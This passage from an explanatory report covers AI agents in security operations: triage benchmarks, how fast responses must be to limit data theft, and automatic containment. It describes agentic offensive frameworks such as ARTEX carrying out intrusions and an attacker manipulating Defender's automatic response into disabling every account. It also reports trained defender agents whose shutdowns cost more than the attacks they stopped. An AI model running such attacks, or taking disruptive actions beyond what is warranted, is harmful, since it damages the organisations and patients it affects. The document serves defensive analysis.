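The five simpler methods ran only on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these miss rates shouldn't be taken as the limit of what agents can do now. A stronger model might choose better searches, or recognize that a search with no results doesn't prove an alarm is false.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the method. The researchers ran AIDA with five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the set of 300 alerts, 54 of which came from attacks. Qwen3.5, a small model with 9 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1, catching 50 attack alerts with one false alarm. A version of Llama 3.1 of almost the same size caught five. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, caught 33. Gemma4 caught all 54, but more than a third of its escalations were false. If a supplier replaces the model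 in a triage product, the product could perform very differently even if its design stays the same, so a hospital using it would be wise to repeat its tests after every such change.

Other benchmarks measure different parts of a security analyst's work, so their scores aren't comparable with these:

- CyberSOCEval covers the analysis of malicious software and reasoning about threat intelligence, meaning reports on attackers and their methods. A model could be excellent at both and still close the wrong alerts.
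- ExCyTIn-Bench gives an agent tables of security logs and a question about an attack, and the agent has to query the tables, often several times, to find the answer. This tests searching, which was the weak point of the agents in ALERT-BENCH. But the question already implies that there is something to find, whereas a tier-1 analyst usually starts with an alert that means nothing.
- SIABench does test triage. It supplies each alert together with a selected recording of network traffic, which the agent can examine with security tools. The agent therefore never has to decide where to look, and it can't make the mistake of searching in the wrong place and concluding that all is well.

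Of the four, ALERT-BENCH is closest to the tier-1 work that a SOC might want an agent to take over, although its alerts are easy. ExCyTIn-Bench may be more informative about tier-2 and tier-3 work, in which analysts know there has been an intrusion and want to reconstruct it. No human analysts worked through the ALERT-BENCH alerts, so it is unclear whether 3.1% is better or worse than a tired analyst would manage.

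### Assistants in use

Evidence from working SOCs is thinner, and much of it comes from companies that sell the products. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a study by Microsoft employees, compared organisations before and after they adopted Microsoft's security assistant. Adoption was associated with a drop of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. The study was observational, so the adopters may have been improving for other reasons, such as hiring more staff.

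Time to resolution is also a poor measure of triage quality, because an assistant that wrongly closes a real alert in 12 seconds improves the average. A buyer would need to know how many real alerts the assistant dismissed, which the vendor may not know.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months, when they were free to choose how to use it. They mostly wanted help understanding technical records, such as an unfamiliar command, or wording their reports, and they generally made the final judgment themselves. This use avoids most of the failures in ALERT-BENCH, since the person still decides when the evidence is sufficient, but it saves less time than an agent that closes alerts unaided. In a 2025 survey of security chiefs by Splunk, which sells SIEM software, 56% said they were working out which tasks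 should go to AI and which to people.

The AIDA paper recommends using the system to support analysts, with human review of high-impact decisions. Reviewing the alerts it dismisses, however, would catch few mistakes. In the example of 10,000 alerts, AIDA would dismiss about 9,870, and on average 0.3 of those would be real. A supervisor who checked dismissed alerts at random would have to read about 32,000 to find one mistake, which at ten minutes each would take more than two and a half years of full-time work.

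Planting test alerts is much more efficient. The hospital can hire testers to imitate data thefts, let the resulting alerts enter the ordinary queue, and count how many the agent closes. If the hospital doesn't reveal to the agent or the night shift which alerts are planted, it can test both and find out whether the agent misses more than the people it would replace.

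## Whether an alarm comes early enough to limit the theft

Judging an alert correctly is only one of the steps between an intrusion and a response, and every step takes time. The hospital can save some of its data only if

detection + triage + authorisation + action < time the intruder needs to finish copying

The intruder's time and the hospital's time both start when the intruder gets in. Detection is the time until an alert appears. Triage includes the time the alert spends in a queue, authorisation is the wait for an authorised person to approve a response, and action is the delay before the response takes effect. To save all of the data, the hospital has to complete all four steps before the copying starts.

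Suppose an alert appears 15 minutes after the intruder logs in as the technician. The alert waits 20 minutes in the queue, an analyst spends 10 minutes on it, finding a manager takes 25, and cutting off the account takes 5. The intruder has access for 75 minutes in total. An agent as quick as AIDA, which judged each alert in 12.7 seconds, would reduce that to about 45 minutes. Finding the manager would take up more than half of the remaining time, and a better model can't shorten that search.

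At night, the wait for an analyst may be the longest delay. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, who says that a rural hospital may have nobody watching alerts overnight. If an alert arrives at 2 am and the first analyst starts work at 8 am, the alert goes unread for at least six hours.

Detection can be slow even when logs record the attack. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on the company's investigations of more than 750 major incidents. In many of them, the evidence was in the logs, but staff had to piece it together from several disconnected sources during the attack. Software that combines those sources automatically could save a lot of time, although the best version of risk-based alerting adds a half-hour wait.

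The action can also take longer than it seems to. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to responding faster, warns that an intruder who is already logged in may stay logged in after the SOC disables the account. If the session stays valid for another eight hours, the action takes eight hours, even if the SOC disabled the account immediately.

### Why a late response can't undo a theft

If an intruder damages a server, the hospital can wipe it and rebuild it from a backup. It can also restore files that ransomware has locked, unless the intruder has destroyed the backups too. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now often try to do this. A late response to this kind of damage is expensive, but it can still return the machine to its earlier state.

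A theft leaves the originals untouched, so there is nothing to restore. The harm comes from the copy, which is on a machine the hospital doesn't control. The police might seize that machine, or the thief might promise to delete the files in return for payment, but neither would prove that no other copy exists.

Palo Alto Networks found that extortion based on encryption fell 15% from the previous year, as more attackers skipped encryption and went straight to data theft and disruption. Victims therefore lose a warning, because staff notice locked files immediately but may not notice copied ones at all.

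Passwords and access keys are a partial exception, because the hospital can change them. An alarm that comes after someone steals a password can still prevent the theft of patient records if the hospital changes the password before the thief uses it.

### How much data a partial response saves

Suppose the hospital's 400,000 patient records, with their scanned documents, take up 100 gigabytes, and the intruder copies them out at 100 megabits a second. There are eight bits in a byte, so 100 gigabytes is 800,000 megabits, and the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. If the copying runs at a steady rate, the share saved is

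1 − (time from the start of copying to the cut-off / time the whole transfer would take)

Cutting the connection after 30 minutes stops the transfer at 22.5 gigabytes and keeps about 77% of the data from being stolen. Roughly 90,000 patients are exposed and 310,000 are protected.

The result depends heavily on the amount of data. This table shows four thefts over the same connection, including a file of credentials and a text-only database with two kilobytes per patient.

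| What the intruder copies | Time to copy all of it | Saved if cut off after 30 seconds | After 30 minutes | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, 10 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text-only patient database, 800 megabytes | 64 seconds | 53% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Records with scanned documents, 100 gigabytes | 2 hours 13 minutes | Over 99% | 77% | Nothing |
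| Archive of X-rays and scans, 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78% |

Theft of the text-only database may harm patients the most, because the database could contain every name, date of birth and diagnosis, yet it takes about a minute to copy. The percentages also weight every gigabyte equally, but an intruder who copies the most sensitive files first can do most of the harm in the first few minutes.

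A faster connection leaves less time to respond. At a gigabit per second, thieves could copy the 100 gigabytes in just over 13 minutes, so a response after half an hour would save none of the data. Thieves who slow their transfers to avoid notice give defenders more time. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 22 hours, and cutting the connection after 30 minutes would save nearly 98% of the data, if the system still detected the slower transfer.

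### How fast intruders move

The FBI's guide gives several measurements of attack speed from companies' own reports. The average breakout time is from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, and the time to data theft is from Palo Alto Networks. The FBI dates the Palo Alto Networks cases to 2025, but KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives October 2024 as the start of the period covered.

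The figure for the time to privileged access (administrator-level powers) comes by way of an earlier FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and matches a finding in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Mandiant measured the hand-off between criminal groups in its 2025 investigations.

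| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes (average) | Entry | Intruder reaches a second machine | Criminal intrusions in 2025, from CrowdStrike |
| 72 minutes (fastest quarter) | Entry | Data theft begins | Over 750 incidents in more than 50 countries, October 2024 to September 2025, from Palo Alto Networks |
| Under 3 hours (some cases) | Intruder picks the target | Intruder has privileged access | Several intrusions by one state-aligned group in 2026, from Microsoft |
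| 22 seconds (median) | Entry by one group | Hand-off to another group | Investigations in 2025 that involved a hand-off, from Mandiant |

The figures have different start and end points, so they don't form a single timeline. "Under 3 hours" includes the time the intruder spent getting in, so it isn't necessarily slower than 72 minutes.

CrowdStrike says breakout was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds to break out. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports another case in which data theft began four minutes after entry. Any process that involved finding a manager would have been too slow in both cases. But the water utility in CISA's exercise isolated all three workstations within 20 minutes, so a well-run SOC can beat the average. Breakout matters because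 the SOC then has to find and isolate more than one machine, though the second may not hold valuable data.

Palo Alto Networks' figure of 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, is more relevant to theft. It covers only the fastest quarter of cases, so defenders had longer in most of the others. It also marks only the start of the copying. If the hospital's intruder starts copying 72 minutes after entry and needs another 133 minutes to copy the 100 gigabytes, the theft ends at 205 minutes. The 75-minute response would interrupt the copying after three minutes and prevent about 98% of the data from being copied. The 45-minute response would prevent the theft entirely. If nobody acted on the alert until 8 am, all of the data would already have been copied.

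Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls an older industry target obsolete. The target allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remediate it, or 71 minutes if the steps follow one another. That is too slow to confine a typical criminal to the first machine, but a team that met the target would still finish before the theft in most of Palo Alto Networks' cases, and so prevent many thefts. In the fastest quarter of cases, the team would have at most a minute to spare, a margin few teams could rely on.

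Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's malware, or a hidden connection for it, during the first infection. The second group can then start work as soon as it connects, though it doesn't necessarily steal anything in the next minute. A routine malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a much more serious intrusion. Mandiant advises treating such alerts as high priority, which would be difficult for a SOC that works through its queue in order of severity.

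### Attacks run by AI agents

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both link the faster attacks of 2025 to criminals' use of AI. Some of the increase in speed had simpler causes, such as criminals installing malware in advance for their partners. The figures predate the tools that worried officials most in late 2026.

The best known of these tools is ARTEX, which a developer released in July 2026 for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). A person describes a goal in ordinary language, and several language-model agents carry out the steps, from looking for weaknesses to copying data out of the system. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already made copies.

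ARTEX is one of the tools that officials call "agentic offensive frameworks". The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that it lets people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. CISA says agentic offensive frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, but attackers still use the same techniques and exploit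 the same weaknesses.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same conclusion in its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September, but that none of the weaknesses were new and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises a notice of 5 December in which the bureau says that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

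Existing detection rules may catch these attacks because the techniques are familiar. The frameworks also search exhaustively and try many routes, which the NCSC says makes them easy to detect for now, though later versions may be stealthier. The FBI agrees that the traffic may set off alerts but says the speed of the attacks leaves defenders little time for a coordinated response. Defenders may therefore detect a larger share of attacks, but a smaller share of those detections may come in time.

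When attackers hit more organisations, they also set off more alerts, which wait longer for review if the number of analysts stays the same. According to Greig, incident response firms told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Some of the victims presumably had to wait longer for outside help.

Microsoft investigated a noisy, fast campaign and attributed it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's attempts failed. On 11 October alone there were more than 111,000 failed logins, and nearly 98% of the activity met an account lockout. Even Denning's simple rule about failed passwords would presumably have flagged some of these attempts. No analyst or manager had to approve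 the lockouts at the time.

The group had more success when it obtained credentials for ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that many companies had already authorised to read their Microsoft 365 data. It then made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. In a November alert, the FBI said the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, but in a later guide it said only that the attackers tried to sign in to that many, so it is unclear how many were breached.

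At 2,900 attempts a minute, software could try each of 2,250 customers once in about 47 seconds. Microsoft, which runs the platform, could see an enormous burst of sign-ins across all of them, but a single customer might have seen only one, by a backup application it trusted. Each victim's best hope was therefore a quick warning from Microsoft or ConnectWise.

The three-hour figure comes from this campaign, and Canadian officials have described similar incidents. This speed is alarming mainly because the agents can work on many targets at once, at any hour. A skilled person could perhaps gain privileged access to one badly protected network in three hours, but not to the networks of dozens of organisations over the same weekend.

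### When a late alarm still saves most of the data

A response that takes days can still limit a slow theft. The intruder who opens 75 patient files a day to stay under the detector's threshold would have taken 9,150 after 122 days, the median dwell time for espionage in Mandiant's cases. Stopping the intruder then would protect nearly 98% of the hospital's 400,000 records.

Some slow thefts have no natural end. A spy who reads a minister's email wants future messages as well as past ones, so an alarm after four months still protects everything the minister has yet to write, though not the messages already copied.

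A long dwell time doesn't prove that the copying was slow, though. An intruder may copy the whole archive on the first day and stay for a year to collect additions. An alarm on day 122 would then protect only the data added after that day. Investigators can tell whether the data was copied early or gradually only if the logs of the early transfers survive.

Defenders have more chances to catch an intruder who waits before copying anything. Suppose the hospital's detectors and staff have a 2% chance of catching an intruder on any given day, independently of the other days. If the intruder spends 60 days exploring before touching the patient records, the chance of catching them first is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. If the intruder starts copying after 72 minutes, the chance is about 0.1%. The 70% figure would be far too high for an intruder on an unmonitored router.

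### Which thefts detection can limit

Detection can limit a theft when the copying takes longer than the response. This is the case for most bulk thefts of scans, video or whole servers, and for continuing espionage. In these cases, even an alarm raised only once data has started leaving is useful, and each minute saved in triage or authorisation protects a measurable amount of data.

When the valuable data is small, an alarm on the transfer usually reveals the theft too late to limit it. The hospital has 64 seconds to save part of its text-only database and less than one second to save a file of credentials. To protect either, it needs an earlier alarm, such as one on the clerk's login from an unfamiliar machine or on the first use of the technician's account at midnight. Whether that alarm leaves enough time depends on what the intruder still has to do before the transfer. A criminal who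 has to find the right server may need an hour or more, which is enough time for a SOC like the water utility's to respond.

Some thefts have no earlier stage for the victim to detect. A dishonest employee starts with access to the records, and so does someone who steals the key a backup service uses to read them. If the files are small, the hospital's first useful alert may come after the copying is over, even if its detector makes no mistakes. Limiting that theft depends on decisions the hospital made beforehand, such as how many records one account or application can read in an hour. At 1,000 records an hour, copying all 400,000 would take nearly 17 days.

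## Automatic containment: what it can do and what a mistake costs

A limit on how many records an account can read in an hour slows a thief even if nobody has noticed the theft. Most other containment measures begin with an alert, and if the alert is false, they interrupt legitimate work. Such an interruption can delay a clerk by an hour, or it could close an emergency department.

### The main containment actions

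The table lists six common actions and applies them to the hospital, where an intruder is using the technician's account.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves open | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Nearly all traffic to and from that machine | Other machines, and any passwords the intruder has already stolen | Release the machine from a console |
| Disable an account | New logins with that account | Sessions that are already open, and other accounts | Enable the account again |
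| End open sessions | Access through existing logins | A new login, if the intruder has the password | The user logs in again |
| Revoke keys | Programs that log in with a stolen key | Other keys, including any the intruder created | Issue a new key and install it wherever programs used the old one |
| Block outgoing traffic | Transfers through the hospital's own network | Copying from one cloud service to another | Remove the block |
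| Take a service offline | All use of the service | Copies of the data in backups and other systems | Restart the service and check that it works |

Microsoft has added automatic isolation to Defender, its EDR product. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, an isolated machine loses most of its network traffic but stays connected to security services, so staff can presumably still examine it. The preview version worked only on workstations. It excluded servers and domain controllers, the machines that check users' passwords, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*.

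Defender can also disable a user in the organisation's directory of accounts or temporarily "contain" the user, according to Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption*. Containment leaves the account active, but computers that run Defender refuse certain incoming connections from it. Appel's *Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft 365 XDR* lists remote desktop and file sharing among these connections, and notes that containment can also end remote-desktop sessions already in progress. A router that doesn't run Defender would still accept the account.

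Disabling an account may not remove an intruder who has already logged in. Many applications check only that the session token issued at login is genuine and hasn't expired, not whether the account is still active in the directory. The intruder can therefore keep reading patient records until the token expires or the application ends the session.

The FBI's Countershift guide, *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, suggests a simple test in which staff log in with a practice account, block its new sign-ins, and check that the open session ends and other users can still work. The guide also recommends revoking the account's tokens and authentication factors, since an intruder may have registered their own phone for the second login check. Ending sessions without changing the password achieves little, because the intruder can log straight back in.

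Keys are harder to deal with because programs use them, often in places nobody has listed. If the hospital revokes the key that its backup service uses, the intruder loses access but the backups stop too. If it replaces only some of the stolen keys, the intruder may use the others to return. This mistake hurt the makers of Trivy, a security scanner.

If only one outside address is blocked, an intruder can send the data somewhere else. Blocking all outgoing traffic from the records server is more effective, but may also stop test results from reaching outside clinics. Taking the server offline is the most drastic option. The FBI points out that some industrial and safety systems may be safer in a restricted mode, which might allow only known users or approved networks and switch off nonessential functions.

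Actions are often easy to reverse in the software. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a console that lists automatic and manual actions, where staff can enable a disabled account or release a contained device. But reversing an action doesn't recover the time already lost. The risk trackr.live emphasises is that someone isolated by mistake can't reach anyone for 90 minutes.

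### When an uncertain alarm justifies action

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the probability p that it is real. Let B be the loss that the hospital averts by acting now if there is an attack, and C the cost of acting if there isn't one. On average, acting gains p × B from real attacks and loses (1 − p) × C from false alarms. It is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the hospital should act when

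p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is $1 million and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work. The threshold is 500 / 1,000,500, or about 0.05%, so the hospital should isolate the laptop even if only one alarm in 2,000 is real. If wrongly shutting down the records server costs $200,000, the threshold is 200,000 / 1,200,000, or about 16.7%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, about 8% of the alerts the AIDA agent escalated were real. At that probability, the hospital should isolate a laptop immediately but shouldn't shut down the server without further evidence. This may be partly why Microsoft limited its preview to workstations. Isolating a laptop for each of the 117 false escalations would cost $58,500, much less than one successful theft.

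The formula needs a reliable p, which is hard to get. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) describes new models that return a probability instead of text. In its example, a SOC closes an alert automatically if the model gives it more than a 97% chance of being harmless. The SOC would close an alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, although the formula would justify isolating a laptop at 0.05%. A 3% cut-off is right for a $500 isolation only if the average loss averted is about $16,000. That figure may be realistic for routine malware, but not for an intruder near the patient records.

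A model's probability also depends on the information it receives. The same article, by a company that sells alert investigation, reports on 82,000 alerts that led to a live scan of a computer's memory. The scans found about 2,600 active infections, and the EDR had already reported 51% of them as dealt with. A model given only the EDR's report would reasonably classify the computer as safe.

The formula leaves out several other things:

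- The action may not work. If shutting the server prevents only a tenth of the $1 million loss because the intruder has another copy of the data, B falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 67%.
- Mistakes can happen together. Isolating one laptop may cost $500, but isolating every laptop on a ward at once costs far more than $500 each. A faulty rule could do this in seconds, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in 2024.
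- Money is a poor measure of some harms. A figure of $200,000 for a server shutdown might cover cancelled appointments, but hardly a patient who receives the wrong drug because a doctor couldn't check an allergy.
- Attackers can respond to the rule. If they know that certain activity triggers a shutdown, they may imitate it in order to cause one.

The last risk has been demonstrated in a test network. In research described in an article reposted on longform.social, a tester triggered Defender's automatic response and got it to disable all 18 accounts, including the administrator's. For an attacker who wants to disrupt a hospital, C is the goal, and the attacker partly controls p. Microsoft advises keeping the automatic response on and adjusting it for different groups of devices, according to daily.dev. It would also help to limit how many accounts the software can disable in an hour and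 to have an emergency administrator account that it can't disable.

### Giving permission before the attack

In its guide, the FBI recommends that organisations settle most approvals before an attack. They should check whether each protection is set to act or only to send an alert, and write down what the person on call may do without asking, which might include disabling an account or restricting a remote connection. They should also name someone to decide when the usual approver can't be reached.

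Decisions that could interrupt an essential service stay with the person responsible for it. That person writes down in advance when they would take the service offline, for example if data is being stolen or an attacker is confirmed to control the systems that run it. The FBI also suggests mapping which other services depend on the essential one. At the hospital, the map might show that the pharmacy's software stops working when the records server does.

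The FBI advises starting with narrow, reversible automatic actions and setting a time to review each one. In an approved test, the protection should take effect and notify someone, and the person named to reverse it should then reverse it. In its alert on attacks by AI agents, CISA similarly tells organisations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

The alternative is to require human approval each time. An approver may know that the technician is moving records tonight or that surgeons are using the server. But approval takes time, and the same formula can estimate whether the delay is worth it.

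Finding a manager took 25 minutes in the earlier example. An intruder who needs 133 minutes to copy 100 gigabytes would copy about 19% of the data in that time. If the whole theft would cost $1 million and the loss grows evenly, waiting costs about $187,500 when the alarm is real. With that amount as B, shutting down the server without asking is justified only when p is above 52%, while isolating a laptop without asking is justified above about 0.3%. (This assumes that the manager always makes the right decision. If the manager sometimes doesn't, waiting is worth less.)

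At an 8% probability, the hospital should isolate the laptop automatically but ask before shutting down the server. However, an intruder can copy the text-only patient database in about a minute, so waiting 25 minutes costs the full $1 million, and the threshold for shutting down the server without asking falls back to 16.7%. The FBI's written conditions are most useful for data that can be copied this quickly, because someone on the night shift can apply them without finding a manager.

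People can also set limits for an AI agent in advance. In *PocketAgents* (2026), language-model agents investigate and write structured reports, and a separate manifest file limits which actions they can request in those reports. The paper argues that recognising suspicious behaviour is only part of the difficulty, because someone must also decide which behaviour can safely trigger an action.

### Training software to choose the response

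Playbooks follow instructions that people wrote beforehand. Researchers have spent years trying to train software that chooses its own response, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network and learns which ones lead to better scores.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, which are public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. Entrants trained one defender for a small company network in the first two, and several defenders for a drone network in the third.

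Some early entries did very well. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning defender that lost at most 8.09 points on average over 100 steps, in a simulation that deducts 10 points for every step an operational server is compromised. But it faced only three programmed attackers, one of which did nothing. According to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), the winner of the first challenge included a controller that chose actions based on the type of attacker it faced. This is a sensible approach in a competition with known opponents, but a hospital doesn't know in advance who will attack it.

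The fourth challenge uses a larger company network and a team of defenders. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach services, and when the attacker carries out damaging actions. Scores closer to zero are better. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the two entries whose developers had released working models, and both came close to their published scores. KEEP scored −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, compared with −129.53.

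However, the scores were a poor measure of how well each defender stopped attacks. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a "Restore", which rebuilds a machine from a clean copy, and the challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. In a direct comparison, H-MARL scored 51 points better than the other defender, and 40 of those points came from ordering fewer rebuilds. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its rebuilds were correct.

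Rice and colleagues also changed the attacker to gain full control of machines faster and spend more time causing damage. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, making each loss about six times as large. Training is also unpredictable. When the researchers repaired some faults in the training software and trained KEEP three more times, the final scores ranged from −190 to −317.

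Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a response policy learned this way on a working network, although fixed playbooks already isolate machines automatically. One obstacle is that simulators differ from real networks. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites success rates as low as 66% when researchers moved trained defenders from a simulation to an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a defender trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

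### A test with 37 machines and five people

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows this disruption in an experiment on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails, opened files and used internal websites. Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait.

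The researchers gave each machine a value for keeping its data secure and another for keeping it available. A defender paid a cost for every period in which the attacker had full control of a machine, and also for every period in which a machine was offline or cut off. They compared these defenders:

- One did nothing.
- A simple rule disabled or restricted whatever an alert pointed to.
- Vejde, a reinforcement-learning agent, trained in a simulator that produced no false alerts.
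- A second version of Vejde trained with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones.
- Five people with experience of reading logs did the same job through a dashboard.

One version of the attacker explored the network widely, while the other headed for the payroll machine. The table gives average costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better.

| Defender | Exploring attacker: cost of attack | Cost of defence | Total | Direct attacker: cost of attack | Cost of defence | Total |
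|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Vejde | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Vejde trained with errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Every automated defender prevented most of the exploring attacker's damage, but two caused so much disruption that doing nothing would have been less harmful overall. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing was less harmful overall than using any of the automated defenders. The human defenders limited the exploring attacker's damage as well as the best automated defender, and their defence cost was less than a fifth of any automated defender's.

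False alerts explain much of the difference. With simulated employees present, each type of attack signal had an average 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at each step, over three times the rate used to train the more cautious version of Vejde. That version still did much better than the one trained without errors, so more realistic training might narrow the remaining gap.

Five people are a very small sample, and only two of them faced the exploring attacker. Mistakes also counted heavily in the test because the defenders had no command to bring a machine back, whereas a real SOC can release an isolated laptop after a false alarm. The results also depend on how much an attack is assumed to cost. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that against the direct attacker, attacks would have to cost roughly 30% more before any of the automated defenders was worth using.

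### Language models that plan a response

A language model can read logs directly and suggest actions that nobody programmed into a simulator. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a fairly small model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. At each step, the model proposes three actions, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one that should lead to the quickest recovery. This comparison is meant to filter out hallucinations, meaning actions that sound plausible but don't help.

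The order of the actions matters. In one example, ransomware has infected a server. A good plan disconnects the server, looks for other infected machines and copies the disk as evidence before wiping it. If the plan began with wiping the disk, investigators might never learn what the intruder took.

The researchers tested the model on logs of 25 incidents from earlier studies. They scored recovery by the number of steps it took, not by minutes, and added a penalty for unnecessary steps, so lower scores are better. Their model averaged 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5, the best of three large general models. Without the planning stage, their model averaged 20.87. About 8.4% of its actions were ineffective, and 3% of its plans failed to restore the system.

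*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) adds a way to correct a plan during an incident. The model predicts which alerts should come next, and if different ones arrive, it revises its explanation of the attack and plans again. The paper reports recovery up to 23% faster than with large general models.

These tests compare written plans with known good answers, and nobody carried out the plans on a working network. The general models in the 2025 study are also far behind today's. Hammar and colleagues still recommend that, in most cases, a person check the plan before anyone carries it out. A 3% failure rate may be acceptable when software only suggests plans to an analyst, but it is less acceptable when the software can wipe a server.

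In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) let language models act on live test networks, setting an attacking agent against defending agents that could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond to them. In a scenario based on military intelligence, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended speed.

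A smaller model, intended for organisations that can't send their data to a cloud service, detected the attacker in the company network ten times faster. But it didn't replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out, so containment failed and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same result as with no defender.

The successful results are impressive, although some of the benefit came from strengthening the machines, which is prevention rather than containment. The scores also count only what the attacker captured, not any disruption the defence caused. The first version of Vejde in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment would have scored very well on that measure.

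### Automatic response in use

Automatic containment already operates on a large scale, but public evidence about its accuracy is scarce. Cyber Security News reports that, according to Microsoft, Defender disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month. It also reports a "300% decrease" in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks on customers, which is impossible because a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%. The monthly figure would be more informative if Microsoft also published how many automatic actions staff later reversed as mistakes and how many of the attacks would have failed anyway.

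Simple measures can work very well, as account lockouts did against most of Storm-0940's login attempts. A lockout needs no model and is easy to reverse, so the threshold for triggering one can be very low.

A case that Microsoft describes ended less well. The first malicious action by a stolen account exposed all the credentials in the organisation's Windows directory. Microsoft concluded that by then it was no longer feasible to stop the intruder from taking complete control of the network. The intruder also gained access to every mailbox. Defender revoked an administrator account's sessions after the intruder used a well-known attack tool, but the intruder could already log in as many other people.

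### IBM's study of breach costs

The most widely quoted estimate of what automation is worth comes from IBM, which sells security software and services. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none. The law-firm site Alston Privacy reports that extensive users also identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster.

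The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study for IBM. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), it covered 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than half used AI agents to detect and contain threats, and one in four had not adopted AI or automation in their security operations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the study relied on interviews and included 16 countries and 17 industries.

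IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the $1.93 million as a saving from AI and automation. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the organisations chose how much to automate. Those that automate extensively may also have more security staff, better backups and more complete logs, any of which could make a breach cheaper.

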